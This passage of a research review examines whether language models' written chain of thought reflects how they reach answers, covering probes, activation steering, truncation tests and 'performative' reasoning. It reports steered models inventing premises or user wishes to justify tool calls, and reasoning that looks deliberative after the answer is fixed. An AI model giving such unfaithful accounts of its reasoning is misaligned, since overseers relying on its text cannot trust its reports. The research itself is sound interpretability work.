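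The advantage of the verbose text grew by a median factor of 3.24 under a harsher form of masking. This exaggerates how much wording normally matters, because the concise text without its numbers is little more than blanks and arithmetic signs. Wang and Reid treat the harsher masking as a stress test. The result still shows that models can get some information from the words when the numbers are gone, presumably because a phrase like "gives away" indicates which quantity to subtract.

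In a third experiment, researchers gave six models the reasoning from correct solutions to grade-school maths problems, without the last step. Padding a concise text from about 19 words to about 119 with fluent but irrelevant writing changed accuracy by between −2.5 and +4.9 points. Every model scored 2 to 25 points higher with real reasoning of about 139 words than with the padded text. Padding recovered none of the benefit of the longer reasoning, apart from a small gain for Mistral-7B. Replacing a correct step with a wrong one lowered accuracy by 5 to 20 points. Compressing a model's own 300-word reasoning to about 27 words, with the same calculations, did not detectably lower accuracy.

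For these models, information clearly matters more than the number of tokens. It is harder to establish whether the models use the words in their ordinary sense, because rewording changes more than length. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) found that probes could distinguish a model's own reasoning from a paraphrase with the same meaning. This shows that the wording affects the activations, but not whether it affects the answer. A more direct test would be to change "gives away" to "receives" and check whether the model adds instead of subtracting.

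### Is reasoning mainly in the activations?

Wang (2026; a different Wang) argues in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* that researchers should look for reasoning mainly in a model's activations and treat the text as a partial view of it. The paper compares this hypothesis with two rivals: that models reason mainly through the text they write, and that most gains come from additional computation, whatever form it takes.

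The three hypotheses lead to different predictions. If the answer depends mostly on the text, changing the text's meaning should have the strongest effect on the answer. If it depends mostly on computation, using the same amount of computation in other ways should help about as much. If it depends mostly on the activations, changing them should alter the answer even when the text is missing or wrong, and the answer should often be settled before the text reaches it.

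Wang points out that most experiments can't decide between these. Asking a model to reason in writing gives it both a text and more computation, so a gain could support either. Steering the activations can also change how much computation the model does. Wang therefore asks for six conditions:

- an unchanged baseline
- a change to the meaning of the text
- a control text of similar length without the relevant content
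- a targeted change to the activations
- a sham change to the activations at the same cost
- extra computation with no targeted change to either text or activations

Researchers should also measure when the model settles on its answer, and say in advance which results would count against each hypothesis.

Wang ran experiments along these lines on three models, measuring each method's resource use against a common budget. On grade-school maths, methods that acted on the activations beat the next best kind by 1.9 points. Written reasoning won by 2.3 points on HotpotQA, a set of questions that draw on several documents. The set-up there made the answer depend on a written plan for finding the documents. On harder maths, methods that searched through and checked many attempts won by 3.4 points. Wang concludes that the activations should be the default place to look for reasoning, but does not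 conclude that reasoning is latent in every task.

These comparisons show which method improves accuracy most efficiently, but the models may not ordinarily reach their answers that way. Another of Wang's tests examines more directly how they do. On grade-school maths, corrupting the text while preserving the relevant activations did 4.9 points less damage than preserving the text while disabling the activations. On HotpotQA, corrupting the text did 1.9 points more damage.

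Even this test can't fully separate the effect of the text from the effect of the activations. A written token can affect later tokens only through activations, and those activations partly encode what the model has already written. Preserving them may therefore preserve information the model took from the text before the researchers corrupted it.

### What a test has to hold fixed

To separate the effect of content from that of computation, researchers have to change what the text means while keeping its length, its position and any direct statement of the answer the same. With the disk assistant, they could replace "nobody has touched it in two years" with "somebody opened it two hours ago" in one condition and with an equally long remark about the weather in another. If the assistant asks the user in the first condition but deletes the folder in the second, the difference came from content.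 They could also write the original fact in a cipher, after checking that the assistant can translate it. If the cipher worked as well as English, the assistant would need the information but not the English words.

All the replacement texts should come from the same kind of source. If the model wrote only one of two texts, unfamiliarity with the other could explain a difference in their effects. Pasted text can be unlike anything the model would write. In a pilot by Wang and Reid, all 335 verbose rewrites failed a comparison with the model's own predictions at the first word or word fragment.

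Pasting text into the reasoning also spares the model the work of producing it. If researchers paste in the folder's final slot, the model can use it without tracking the folder. Pasted text can therefore show that a model uses information, but not whether it needed written steps to get that information. To test that, researchers have to let the model write its own reasoning and limit how much or what kind of text it can produce.

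The maze models learned to write an irrelevant trace and then solve the maze by training on hundreds of thousands of examples. To find out how an existing model uses its reasoning, researchers need to change the text without retraining the model.

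## Answers and tool choices that can be read before the reasoning starts

When the disk assistant has read the folder listing but hasn't yet written about it, its activations contain whatever the network has worked out so far. If that includes a firm decision to delete, the reasoning that follows might change nothing. Several research groups have looked for decisions in the activations at this point and can often predict the model's answer or action. They have also tried to change the outcome by changing the activations.

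### Finding a direction and pushing along it

To look for an early decision, researchers build a probe from the activations at the last token before the reasoning. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, used the colon at the end of "Let's think step by step:". At each layer, they subtracted the average activations for prompts that led to "no" from the average for prompts that led to "yes", which gave a direction $\mathbf{w}$. For a new prompt with activations $\mathbf{x}$, the probe's score is the cosine of the angle between $\mathbf{x}$ and $\mathbf{w}$:

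$$s = \frac{\mathbf{x} \cdot \mathbf{w}}{\lVert\mathbf{x}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert}$$

Cox et al. and Esakkiraja et al. both tested their probes on prompts they had not used to build them, and measured success by AUROC. This is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen "yes" prompt higher than a randomly chosen "no" prompt, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Researchers then steer the model with the direction to test whether it affects the answer. Any large change to a network's activations can disrupt it, so they also steer with a vector of the same length in an unrelated direction.

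### Yes-or-no questions

Cox and colleagues tested five models that developers had trained to follow instructions but not to write long reasoning. The models had to say whether a sentence contained an anachronism (in one, a man at the bombardment of Iwo Jima speaks into his iPhone), whether a conclusion followed from a few premises, whether an action was socially acceptable, and whether a sentence about sport was plausible. These are the AUROC scores before any reasoning:

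| Task | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.997 | 0.999 | 0.988 | 0.996 | 1.000 |
| Social acceptability | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.993 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Sports | 0.924 | 0.956 | 0.808 | 0.903 | 0.961 |
| Logical deduction | 0.688 | 0.878 | 0.707 | 0.690 | 0.778 |

The scores are probably slightly too high, because they are for the best layer, which the researchers picked using the test questions. Scores were lowest on logical deduction, where written reasoning also helped most. Reasoning raised Gemma 2 9B's accuracy on that task from 65 to 90 percent, but hardly changed its accuracy on anachronisms.

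The researchers then took 50 correct answers for each model and task and replaced the reasoning with dots. In 18 of the 20 combinations, at most 20 percent of the answers changed. They also had GPT-5 make small edits to the reasoning so that it implied the opposite answer without stating it. On anachronisms, this changed between 52 and 78 percent of answers. The figure for Qwen 2.5 7B was 78 percent, even though the probe predicted its answers on that task almost perfectly. A probe can therefore predict an answer before the reasoning starts even when the answer still depends on the content of the reasoning.

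A low probe score doesn't show that the model needs its reasoning. On logical deduction, the probe scored only 0.690 for Qwen 2.5 3B, but all 50 of the model's answers stayed the same when dots replaced its reasoning. The model could presumably work out the answer when it had to give one, even though the probe couldn't read it clearly at the colon.

### Invented premises and non-sequiturs

For every model and task, steering along the probe's direction flipped more answers than steering along unrelated vectors. The gap was widest for the two largest models, where unrelated vectors flipped fewer answers. Unrelated vectors flipped up to about half the answers, as one would expect if strong steering reduces the model to guessing.

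When the researchers pushed a model towards "yes" on a question about the footballer Lionel Messi, it wrote that he was a basketball player and answered accordingly. In other replies, the premises were true but the conclusion didn't follow from them. One model wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stall, then rejected the statement that limes were the cheapest.

GPT-5-mini sorted a random sample of 200 flipped replies by these two faults. It found 47 with false premises that supported the answer, 40 with true premises that didn't, and 108 with both. Cox and colleagues argue that inventing a premise to fit an answer takes intact reasoning ability. That is plausible for the 47 whose premises supported the answer, but the 108 with both faults look more like general damage. The classifications are somewhat unreliable, since GPT-5-mini gave the same label only 81.5 percent of the time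 when it sorted the sample again.

When a model invents a premise and then follows it, the written premise may have changed the answer. In a non-sequitur, the text doesn't support the new answer, so something else seems to have changed it. That could be the steering itself, because Cox and colleagues kept steering while the model wrote its answer. They acknowledge this and leave testing the effect of steering only the reasoning to future work.

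It is also unclear whether the direction represents an answer. When the researchers checked which tokens each direction made most likely, they found general concepts, such as "impossible" for anachronisms. The network may have detected that an iPhone doesn't belong at Iwo Jima. That is a good reason to answer "yes, this is an anachronism", but detecting it is closer to perceiving that something is bread, in Aristotle's example, than to deciding what to do.

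Results were weaker in GPT-OSS 20B, the one reasoning-trained model in the study. The probe scored above 0.9 only on anachronisms, and steering flipped barely more answers than an unrelated vector did. Cox and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning made the answer depend more on the reasoning. But the steering method may not have suited the model. Esakkiraja and colleagues left the same model out of their own steering experiments because its mixture-of-experts design, which uses only some parts of the network for each token, requires a different steering technique.

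### Choosing to call a tool

Esakkiraja and colleagues used probes to predict, before the first reasoning token, whether a model would call a tool. They studied two reasoning-trained models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, on two benchmarks. When2Call gives the model a request and a list of tools, which may be empty or unsuitable. The researchers built the second benchmark from parts of BFCL, a collection of tool-use problems. The probes' AUROC was above 0.9 in all four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.95 in three.

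These early predictions agreed with those of a probe at the end of the reasoning more than 80 percent of the time, and the later probe's predictions matched the model's action almost perfectly. Where the two probes disagreed, the early probe may have misclassified the activations, or the reasoning may have changed the model's choice.

For steering, the researchers used 100 new examples for each direction. Across models and benchmarks, they give the range of flips as 7 to 79 percent. The rates at the strongest settings were:

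| Model and benchmark | Reasoning | Calls induced | Calls suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | On | 62% | 49% |
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | Off | 29% | 18% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | On | 53% | 26% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | Off | 27% | 20% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | On | 21% | 11% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | On | 79% | 58% |

As a control, they steered with a vector of similar size for true and false statements, taken from an unrelated logic task. The control vector flipped no decisions, so the effect is specific to the tool-call direction.

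In one example, a user typed "play baby Shark", and the only tool available set the volume. Without steering, Qwen3-4B replied that it couldn't play music. With steering, its reasoning again stated that the tool only adjusted the volume, then concluded that "the correct action is to set the volume to 100", and the model did so. Two other language models compared the steered replies with the originals. For Qwen3-4B on When2Call, they agreed on the classification of 58 of the calls that steering induced. In 53 of these, the reasoning included made-up facts, settings or user wishes to support the call.

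Esakkiraja and colleagues take this as evidence that the reasoning rationalises a choice the model has already made. Their examples also allow another reading. When a user asked for a unisex salon in Pleasanton, the probe gave a tool call a probability of 0.9992. When the researchers steered the model against calling the tool, it wrote at length about whether the tool needed a state as well as a city, then asked the user for more details. The steering may have made the model write these doubts, which may in turn have stopped it from calling the tool.

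Even before steering, the examples that flipped also had longer reasoning on average than those that didn't, in all eight combinations of model, benchmark and direction. For induced calls in Qwen3-4B on When2Call, the averages were 420 and 158 tokens. If models write more when a choice is difficult, steering mostly changed choices that were already close.

Researchers can also read which tool a model will choose. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) read the choice at the last token of the prompt and switched it to another tool in 56 to 78 percent of test pairs across eight models. In the disk example, the model's leaning towards using a tool and its choice between listing and deleting could therefore both be readable early.

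### What the prompt gives away

The activations at the end of a prompt reflect everything in the prompt. If a When2Call prompt lists no tools, anyone can predict that the model probably won't call one. The BFCL benchmark combines two collections, one in which no tool fits the request and one in which a tool does, so a probe could score well just by telling them apart.

A text-only baseline helps to measure how much a probe adds to what the prompt's wording reveals. Researchers train a simple classifier on the words of the prompt, with no access to the network, and compare its score with the probe's. Neither Cox and colleagues nor Esakkiraja and colleagues report such a comparison, so we don't know how much their probes add. Even a probe that beats the baseline may do so only because the network represents the prompt's meaning better than the classifier does. The network could encode that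 a tool fits the request without having selected it.

Before the reasoning starts, no probe can distinguish between runs of the same prompt, because the model's random draws come later and the activations at the end of the prompt are the same in every run. If the disk assistant deletes the folder in six runs out of ten, a probe gives all ten the same score. It can still detect the model's tendency to delete the folder.

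Studies can hide this variation by leaving out prompts with mixed outcomes. *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* (Ke, Yin and colleagues, 2026) ran each prompt eight times and kept only those on which the model's choice was always right or always wrong. With reasoning off, its probes predicted unnecessary and omitted tool calls with AUROCs between 0.90 and 1.00 in six models. This shows that consistent behaviour is predictable, but not how many decisions are consistent.

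Ke and colleagues got a different result for Qwen3-4B with reasoning on. They used a probe to predict whether the model would call a tool anyway when no suitable one was available. The probe's average precision, which is high when it ranks real errors above false alarms, was 0.083 at the end of the prompt and 0.676 at the end of the reasoning. Omitted calls were easier to predict early, with an average precision above 0.8 before the reasoning began.

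Esakkiraja and colleagues used the same model and got good predictions of tool calls before the reasoning started. The scores are not directly comparable, because average precision is lower when errors are rare. But a likely reason for the difference is that a probe can't succeed by recognising whether a tool fits when no prompt has a suitable one. Esakkiraja and colleagues' probe may therefore have partly detected whether the tools matched the request, which is information already in the prompt.

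A network may not use the information a probe reads from it, even if the network computed that information itself. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) tested this on a probe for truthfulness in Gemma 2 9B. It broke the activations down into features and compared those that mattered for the probe with those that mattered for the model. Removing features that mattered for both flipped up to 27 percent of outputs. Removing features that mattered only for the probe flipped 6 percent, and removing random features flipped 1 percent.

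### Steering while the model writes

The steering experiments avoid that problem by showing that steering along a direction can change the outcome. But both main studies added their vectors while the model wrote its reasoning, so the outcome could have changed through the text, the activations, or both.

On When2Call, steering Qwen3-4B induced tool calls in 62 percent of examples with reasoning on and 29 percent with it off. If steering affected only the final choice, reasoning should not have made it so much more effective. The written reasoning may amplify its effect. A small change in the activations could make a sentence in favour of calling the tool more likely, and later sentences could build on it.

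But a simpler explanation is that the researchers added the vector at hundreds more tokens with reasoning on, which gave the model a larger total push. Reasoning also made less difference to suppressed calls on BFCL, where the rates were 26 and 20 percent.

Gong and colleagues removed this ambiguity by switching reasoning off and changing the activations only at the last token of the prompt. They gave Qwen3-8B pairs of coding requests that differed in one verb, such as "write" and "discuss", and kept pairs in which the model called a tool for the first but not the second. They then added the average difference in that token's activations between the two kinds of request, at one layer. This made the model call the tool for every "discuss" request in the test set, and subtracting the difference stopped every call for the "write" requests.

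The same vector also worked in long customer-service conversations with many tools. It made the model call a tool at 70 percent of the points where it would otherwise have written text, and stopped 37 percent of the calls the model would otherwise have made. A random vector of the same size changed at most 1.5 percent of these decisions.

Since the model wrote no reasoning, the prompt must have affected its actions directly. Much of the tendency to call a tool came from the part of the prompt that explained how to format a call. On its own, this part raised the probability of a call on coding tasks close to one, while in the full prompt a verb like "discuss" lowered it. So the wording of a request can determine whether a model acts, but this experiment can't show that it does so when the model reasons first.

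Another approach is to steer only the reasoning. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) did this by applying vectors for emotions such as sadness while Qwen3-4B reasoned about choices such as gambles. In several tasks, the choices shifted about as much as when the researchers also steered the final answer. They conclude that much of the effect comes from changes to the reasoning.

Steering may, however, affect the model's choice without acting through the written reasoning. In an ordinary run, the tokens determine everything in the key-value cache. With steering, the cache also depends on the altered activations, so it can carry their influence directly to the later choice. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) found that steering briefly at the start could affect a model's behaviour long afterwards, but its experiments don't show whether a lasting internal state or the generated tokens carried the effect.

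Researchers could separate these routes by letting a steered model write its reasoning, then giving only that text to an unsteered copy, which would compute its own activations. If the copy also sets the volume to 100, the text was enough to produce that choice without steering. They could also paste the unsteered reasoning into a steered run to measure how much steering affects the choice when the text stays the same.

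### Speaking up or staying silent

*Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) compared its probes with a text-only baseline. Qwen3-8B followed group conversations and decided whether to speak, for instance to correct a wrong fact, or stay silent. With reasoning off, the model spoke in 99 percent of the cases where it should have stayed silent and missed 3 percent of the moments when it should have spoken. With reasoning on, those rates were 23 percent and 58 percent.

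Before the reasoning started, a probe predicted the model's decision with an AUROC of 0.664, hardly better than the 0.631 of a classifier given only the words of the prompt. After the reasoning, the probe scored 0.976. Mendi and Bent trained and tested these probes within each type of conversation, so that the probes couldn't succeed by telling the types apart, and they chose layers without looking at the test results.

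They also fine-tuned a version of the model to decide without reasoning first. Its decision was readable at the end of the prompt with an AUROC of 0.997, compared with 0.621 from the text alone. This shows that the method could detect an early decision when there was one, though the high score is unsurprising because the next token was the decision itself.

A probe could read other information from the reasoning model before the model wrote anything. It identified which of five kinds of help the conversation needed about 51 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. By the end of the reasoning, the probe's accuracy had fallen to 34 percent. The model seems to have represented the situation first and reached its decision while writing.

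This result comes from short excerpts, but on full conversations the probe found a modest early signal that the text-only classifier missed. The high score after the reasoning may also come partly from whatever the model had just written about speaking, since that text was now part of its input.

Mendi and Bent therefore changed the reasoning as well. When they kept only the first half, 28 percent of decisions changed. When they replaced all of it with neutral filler of the same length, 40 percent changed. Fewer decisions changed with the real half, so its content mattered, but only modestly. If they had tested only filler, they would have mistaken changes caused by disrupting the usual format for effects of the content.

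### Sums the model has not done yet

Arithmetic gives clearer results, because researchers can look for each intermediate value. In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) gave nine models problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?", along with three examples with the steps written out. They trained separate probes to read the value of each variable at each token and layer.

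While a model was reading this kind of problem, the best probe identified the final answer only 18 to 26 percent of the time, depending on the model. It identified B, which takes a single addition, 29 to 67 percent of the time. During the written reasoning, the best probes identified both values at least 93 percent of the time. On three-step problems, they identified Qwen2.5-7B's final answer 18 percent of the time before the reasoning and 100 percent of the time during it.

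Kudo and colleagues then copied activations from a run on one problem into a run on another. Qwen2.5-7B often gave the other problem's answer when the activations came from the written steps, but its answer rarely changed when they came from the question. The final answer therefore depended mainly on the written reasoning and very little on anything the model had worked out from the question alone.

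In this test, the researchers kept the written steps fixed and let the model produce only the token under study. The experiment therefore shows that the answer depends on the steps, but not whether early activations help decide which steps the model writes. Kudo and colleagues explicitly leave that question aside.

The models also seem to work out values only when they need them. When a problem included a variable that didn't affect the answer, the best probe recovered its value at most 44 percent of the time. The examples had shown the models that they could write out the steps, so they had little need to finish the sum while reading. Some might have done so if they had had to answer immediately.

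Kudo and colleagues think their results are compatible with those of Cox and colleagues. A model can spot an anachronism or judge a sentence about sport from what it already knows. On logical deduction, where it has to combine several premises, the early probes were much weaker.

The disk assistant's choice depends more on knowledge and judgement than on calculation, so it probably resembles the anachronism questions. A probe might well detect a leaning towards deletion as soon as the network has read the listing. But misleading reasoning changed most of the models' answers to the anachronism questions, so a sentence in the assistant's reasoning about deletion being permanent might still make it ask before deleting.

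## When the answer settles, and whether later revisions change it

A probe at the end of the prompt takes one reading, before the model has written anything. Researchers can also track the answer as the model reasons, by stopping the reasoning after each sentence and making the model answer immediately. If the disk assistant chooses to delete the folder when stopped after its first sentence and after every later one, its choice settled early. The later text might still contain "wait" or "let me reconsider", and it is unclear whether such words have any effect by then.

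### Cutting the text after every sentence

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran this truncation test on an assistant with 175 billion parameters. The model wrote 100 reasoning texts for each multiple-choice question, about four sentences long on average. The researchers cut each text off after each sentence in turn, asked the model for its answer, and recorded how often it matched the answer after the full text.

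The curve plots the share of answers that match the model's final answer against the amount of text kept. The area above the curve is zero if the model gives its final answer at every cut, and grows as more answers change late in the text.

| Questions | Area above the curve | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 42% | 43% |
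| MMLU (exams) | 0.12 | 68% | 71% |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 0.12 | 71% | 66% |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 0.11 | 59% | 63% |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 0.07 | 82% | 84% |
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 0.05 | 88% | 90% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 96% | 96% |

Reasoning changed the model's answer more than 60 percent of the time on AQuA, but less than 10 percent of the time on each of the three science sets. On the logic questions, reasoning often changed the answer but hardly improved accuracy, so it must have spoiled nearly as many answers as it corrected.

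On seven of the eight sets, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did. On addition problems, answers depended less on the reasoning when the sums were easier or the model was larger. One would expect this if a larger model can solve more of the problem in a single forward pass.

Lanham and colleagues treat an answer that stops changing as a sign of post hoc reasoning, meaning reasoning written after the conclusion is fixed. They point out that such reasoning can still be faithful.

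### The commitment boundary

Four sentences of reasoning are too few to show much about when an answer settles. Reasoning-trained models write far more, and *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) applied the test to three of them: OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B and Google's gemma-4-26B. The problems came from MATH-500, the AIME 2025 competition, the ZebraLogic set of logic puzzles, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

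After each sentence $i$, they closed the reasoning, added a phrase such as "Therefore, the final answer is", and let the model complete it. The step confidence $p_i$ is the probability of the most likely next token at that point. The commitment boundary $i^*$ is the sentence with the largest rise:

$$\Delta_i = p_i - p_{i-1}, \qquad i^* = \arg\max_i \Delta_i$$

Suppose the confidence is 0.20 before any reasoning and then 0.25, 0.30, 0.90 and 0.92 after each of four sentences. The largest rise is 0.60, at the third sentence, so that sentence is the boundary. The jump doesn't show that the third sentence alone raised the confidence, because it may only have completed a calculation that the first two set up.

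In 3,119 texts by gpt-oss-20b on MATH-500, the largest rise in confidence at a single sentence was typically 4.6 times the second largest. Most of the confidence values were also close to either the starting level or the final level. Both findings are evidence that the model settles suddenly. Finding a boundary is not by itself evidence of this, because whenever confidence rises over a text, some sentence must have the largest rise.

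Gemma 4 often reached its boundary after 13 to 23 percent of its reasoning tokens, while gpt-oss-20b took 43 to 68 percent, depending on the task. The boundary's position depended more on the model than on the task. After the boundary, confidence never fell back below the midpoint between its starting and final levels in any text.

These positions describe a selected group of texts. Scalena and colleagues dropped texts whose question the model could already answer correctly without reasoning, and texts in which reasoning raised confidence in the correct answer by less than 0.5. For the questions the model could answer without reasoning, the answer may have been available before the first sentence, so the share of text written after settling could be even higher in everyday use. The selection also removed any case in which the model abandoned a correct first answer while reasoning.

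### Corrupting the numbers

To check that the two sides of the boundary really differ, the researchers changed some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on AIME problems by between one and five, then forced an answer. These are the shares of runs in which the original answer survived:

| Numbers changed | Before the boundary | After the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

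Errors before the boundary did much more damage than errors after it, but the comparison isn't even. When the researchers corrupted the earlier part, they had already removed everything after the boundary, so the model had only damaged text to work from. When they corrupted the later part, they left the earlier part intact. A closer comparison would corrupt the earlier part and leave the later part in place. The answer might then survive more often, because the later sentences tend to go over it again.

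Changing half the numbers in the later text changed the answer in more than a quarter of runs, so the model was still using that text. Scalena and colleagues call reasoning after the boundary "epiphenomenal", meaning that it is a by-product with no effects, but that seems too strong. The later sentences usually agree with the answer, which is why cutting them changes so little. They can still overturn the answer if they contain something different, so a settled answer, like an intention in Bratman's account, is open to revision.

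The researchers caution against treating the later text as useless. They measured the answer a model gives when forced to answer, and the forcing phrase may push it to commit when it would otherwise have kept going. They also didn't test agents that use tools, which may not have a single final answer.

### Reasoning theatre

Another group compared what a model's activations reveal about its answer with what its text reveals. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, studied the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B on multiple-choice questions. At each point in the reasoning they tried to predict the model's final answer in three ways:

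- a probe that could draw on the activations at every token so far
- a forced answer from the model itself
- a monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, that read only the text and could decline to name an option

On MMLU questions, which mostly test recall, the probe and the forced answer were accurate from the start, while the monitor reached similar accuracy much later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three began near chance and improved gradually. The researchers measured how quickly each method's accuracy rose through the text and used the average difference in slope to measure performativity. This difference is close to zero when the text reveals the answer about as fast as the activations come to encode it.

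| Model and questions | Probe against monitor | Forced answer against monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The contrast between easy and hard questions is large for DeepSeek-R1 and smaller for GPT-OSS. In smaller models built from DeepSeek-R1, the probe was less accurate early in the reasoning, which fits Lanham and colleagues' result about model size.

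One example is a question about the meaning of "New World Order". The probe's confidence in option B was over 90 percent before DeepSeek-R1 had written a word. The model then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, but the probe's confidence did not change.

Boppana and colleagues call such text performative because it reads as open deliberation although the activations already encode a confident answer. The word suggests pretence, but the measurements can't show that the model is pretending. The monitor had instructions not to give an answer until the text pointed to one, so part of the gap exists because the model considered every option before naming one. Many people do the same in exams, even when they recognise the right answer immediately.

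Boppana and colleagues found that the difficulty of the question mattered most, whereas Scalena and colleagues found that it mattered most which model was used. Differences in the texts they selected could explain much of this disagreement. Scalena and colleagues removed the questions a model could answer correctly without reasoning, which are the questions where Boppana and colleagues found the most performative text.

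### Tool choices that almost never change

Most of these tests use exam questions. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, also included two tasks closer to what an assistant does, choosing one tool from a list and writing a search query. They forced an answer after every sentence and counted how often it changed. This table gives the share of cases in which it never changed, from before the first sentence to the end:

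| Task | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-30B | GPT-OSS-20B, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a tool | 97.7% | 99.0% | 87.3% |
| Multiple choice | 58.6% | 67.9% | 56.1% |
| Writing a search query | 53.5% | 60.1% | 74.7% |
| Maths with a numeric answer | 19.4% | 31.2% | 9.9% |

Averaged over the tasks, Qwen3-4B's answer changed in only 32 percent of cases, and the model wrote about 760 more tokens after the last change. The results varied widely by task, with choosing a tool and solving a maths problem at opposite extremes. On harder sets, including GPQA-Diamond and AIME 2026, the models still wrote 32 to 67 percent of their reasoning after the last change.

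Many changes were also brief. On the maths problems, Qwen3-4B's forced answer changed about seven times per text, but only 1.6 times when the researchers ignored answers that did not last for several sentences. Cutting a text in the middle of a thought can produce an answer that the model would never have given otherwise, so the test itself may have caused some of these changes.

The figures for tools may be weaker evidence than they seem that models decide first and explain afterwards. For the disk assistant, they would mean that the delete tool was already the likely choice when the assistant began to write. But the models in this test had to pick exactly one tool, so they couldn't choose to do nothing or ask the user. The right tool may also have been obvious from the request. And an answer that stays the same while the model writes reasons for it might still change in response to a reason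 against it.

Researchers can also identify the last change only in hindsight, because the answer might have changed again if the model had continued the text differently.

### Whether "wait" does anything

Models revise their answers before the commitment boundary. Scalena and colleagues found many texts in which a forced answer would have been confident but different from the final one. For gpt-oss-20b on MATH-500, these intermediate guesses had an average likelihood of 0.69 before the model abandoned them. Texts with at least one such guess were more than twice as long as those without (688 tokens against 306). The model tended to make the same guesses when it attempted a problem again, which suggests they were tempting wrong answers and not noise from the forcing.

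In another of Boppana and colleagues' examples, DeepSeek-R1 had to say what a line of code prints in Python 3. The probe at first predicted, with about 90 percent confidence, the answer that would be right for Python 2. Then the model wrote about how the two versions differ, and both its text and the probe's prediction changed to another answer.

Scalena and colleagues counted sentences that opened with words such as "wait", "but" and "check", and found them about equally common before and after the answer settled. A reader therefore can't tell from these words alone whether the answer might still change.

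Comparing whole responses gives a somewhat better signal. In 215 of DeepSeek-R1's 522 responses to MMLU questions, the probe's confidence in the final answer was at least 90 percent throughout. A language model classified 2.0 percent of the steps in these responses as reconsiderations, realisations or backtracking, compared with 4.5 percent in the others. Such steps were about twice as common in responses where the probe was less confident, which is a weaker result than the claim in Boppana and colleagues' abstract that they occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in confidence.

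The researchers also tested whether written reconsiderations occur near large shifts in the probe's confidence. On MMLU, DeepSeek-R1 was twice as likely to write a reconsideration in the ten steps after a large shift, but this was not the case on GPQA-Diamond. In GPT-OSS, the reconsiderations seemed to come before the shifts. These patterns changed when the researchers altered the window size or the threshold for a shift, so the results can't settle whether the reconsiderations cause the shifts or follow from them.

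Judging what counts as a revision is unreliable. In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) had experts label 60 sentences written by the open model OLMo-3 before and after reinforcement learning. The estimated share of revisions rose from 1.3 to 15.9 percent based on the experts' labels, but fell from 26.0 to 12.9 percent based on one language-model judge's. A second judge's labels showed a rise, as the experts' did.

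A more direct test is to stop the model from using the words. In *Oops, Wait*, Hwang, Heo and colleagues (2026) first found which words were more likely to open a paragraph in reasoning that led to wrong answers. For a 32-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, these included "wait", "alternatively" and "but". Suppressing them lowered the model's accuracy from 81.0 to 77.3 percent, while suppressing words linked to correct answers, such as "therefore", lowered it only to 80.2 percent. QwQ-32B's accuracy fell from 74.7 to 70.1 percent in the same test, but its list included "the" and "in" and not "wait", and banning "the" could disrupt any writing. Accuracy rose slightly in a third model, which was trained on only about a thousand examples.

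So some of these words probably help some models a little. Hwang and colleagues also distinguish two uses of "wait": "rethink", which comes before the largest jump in the answer's probability, and "recall", which comes after it. These labels describe where the word occurs, and the researchers acknowledge that their analysis of it is correlational.

Models can improve without writing "wait". Kou and colleagues report that in 18 training runs on models that hardly ever wrote the word, reinforcement learning raised accuracy by a median of 42.9 points, and the word remained almost absent in 17 of the runs. Revision may not require text either. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) studied models that work through intermediate steps in vectors instead of words. It reports that the models dropped one answer for another in 32 percent of cases, and that accuracy was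 34 percent higher in those cases.

By contrast, *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that models rarely changed course partway through their written reasoning, and that their accuracy was generally lower when they did. This doesn't show that changing course lowers accuracy, because a model has more reason to change course when its first approach is failing.

### Checks that rarely find a mistake

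Much of what a model writes after reaching an answer is checking. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, studied this text in eight reasoning-trained models on five sets of maths problems. They used a language model to find each place where a text reached a possible answer, and counted everything after the first as reflection.

More than 90 percent of reflections left the answer unchanged, and usually less than 2 percent turned a wrong answer into a right one. Reflection took up 16.8 to 47.8 percent of the tokens, depending on the model, and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones, although checking is more useful on hard ones.

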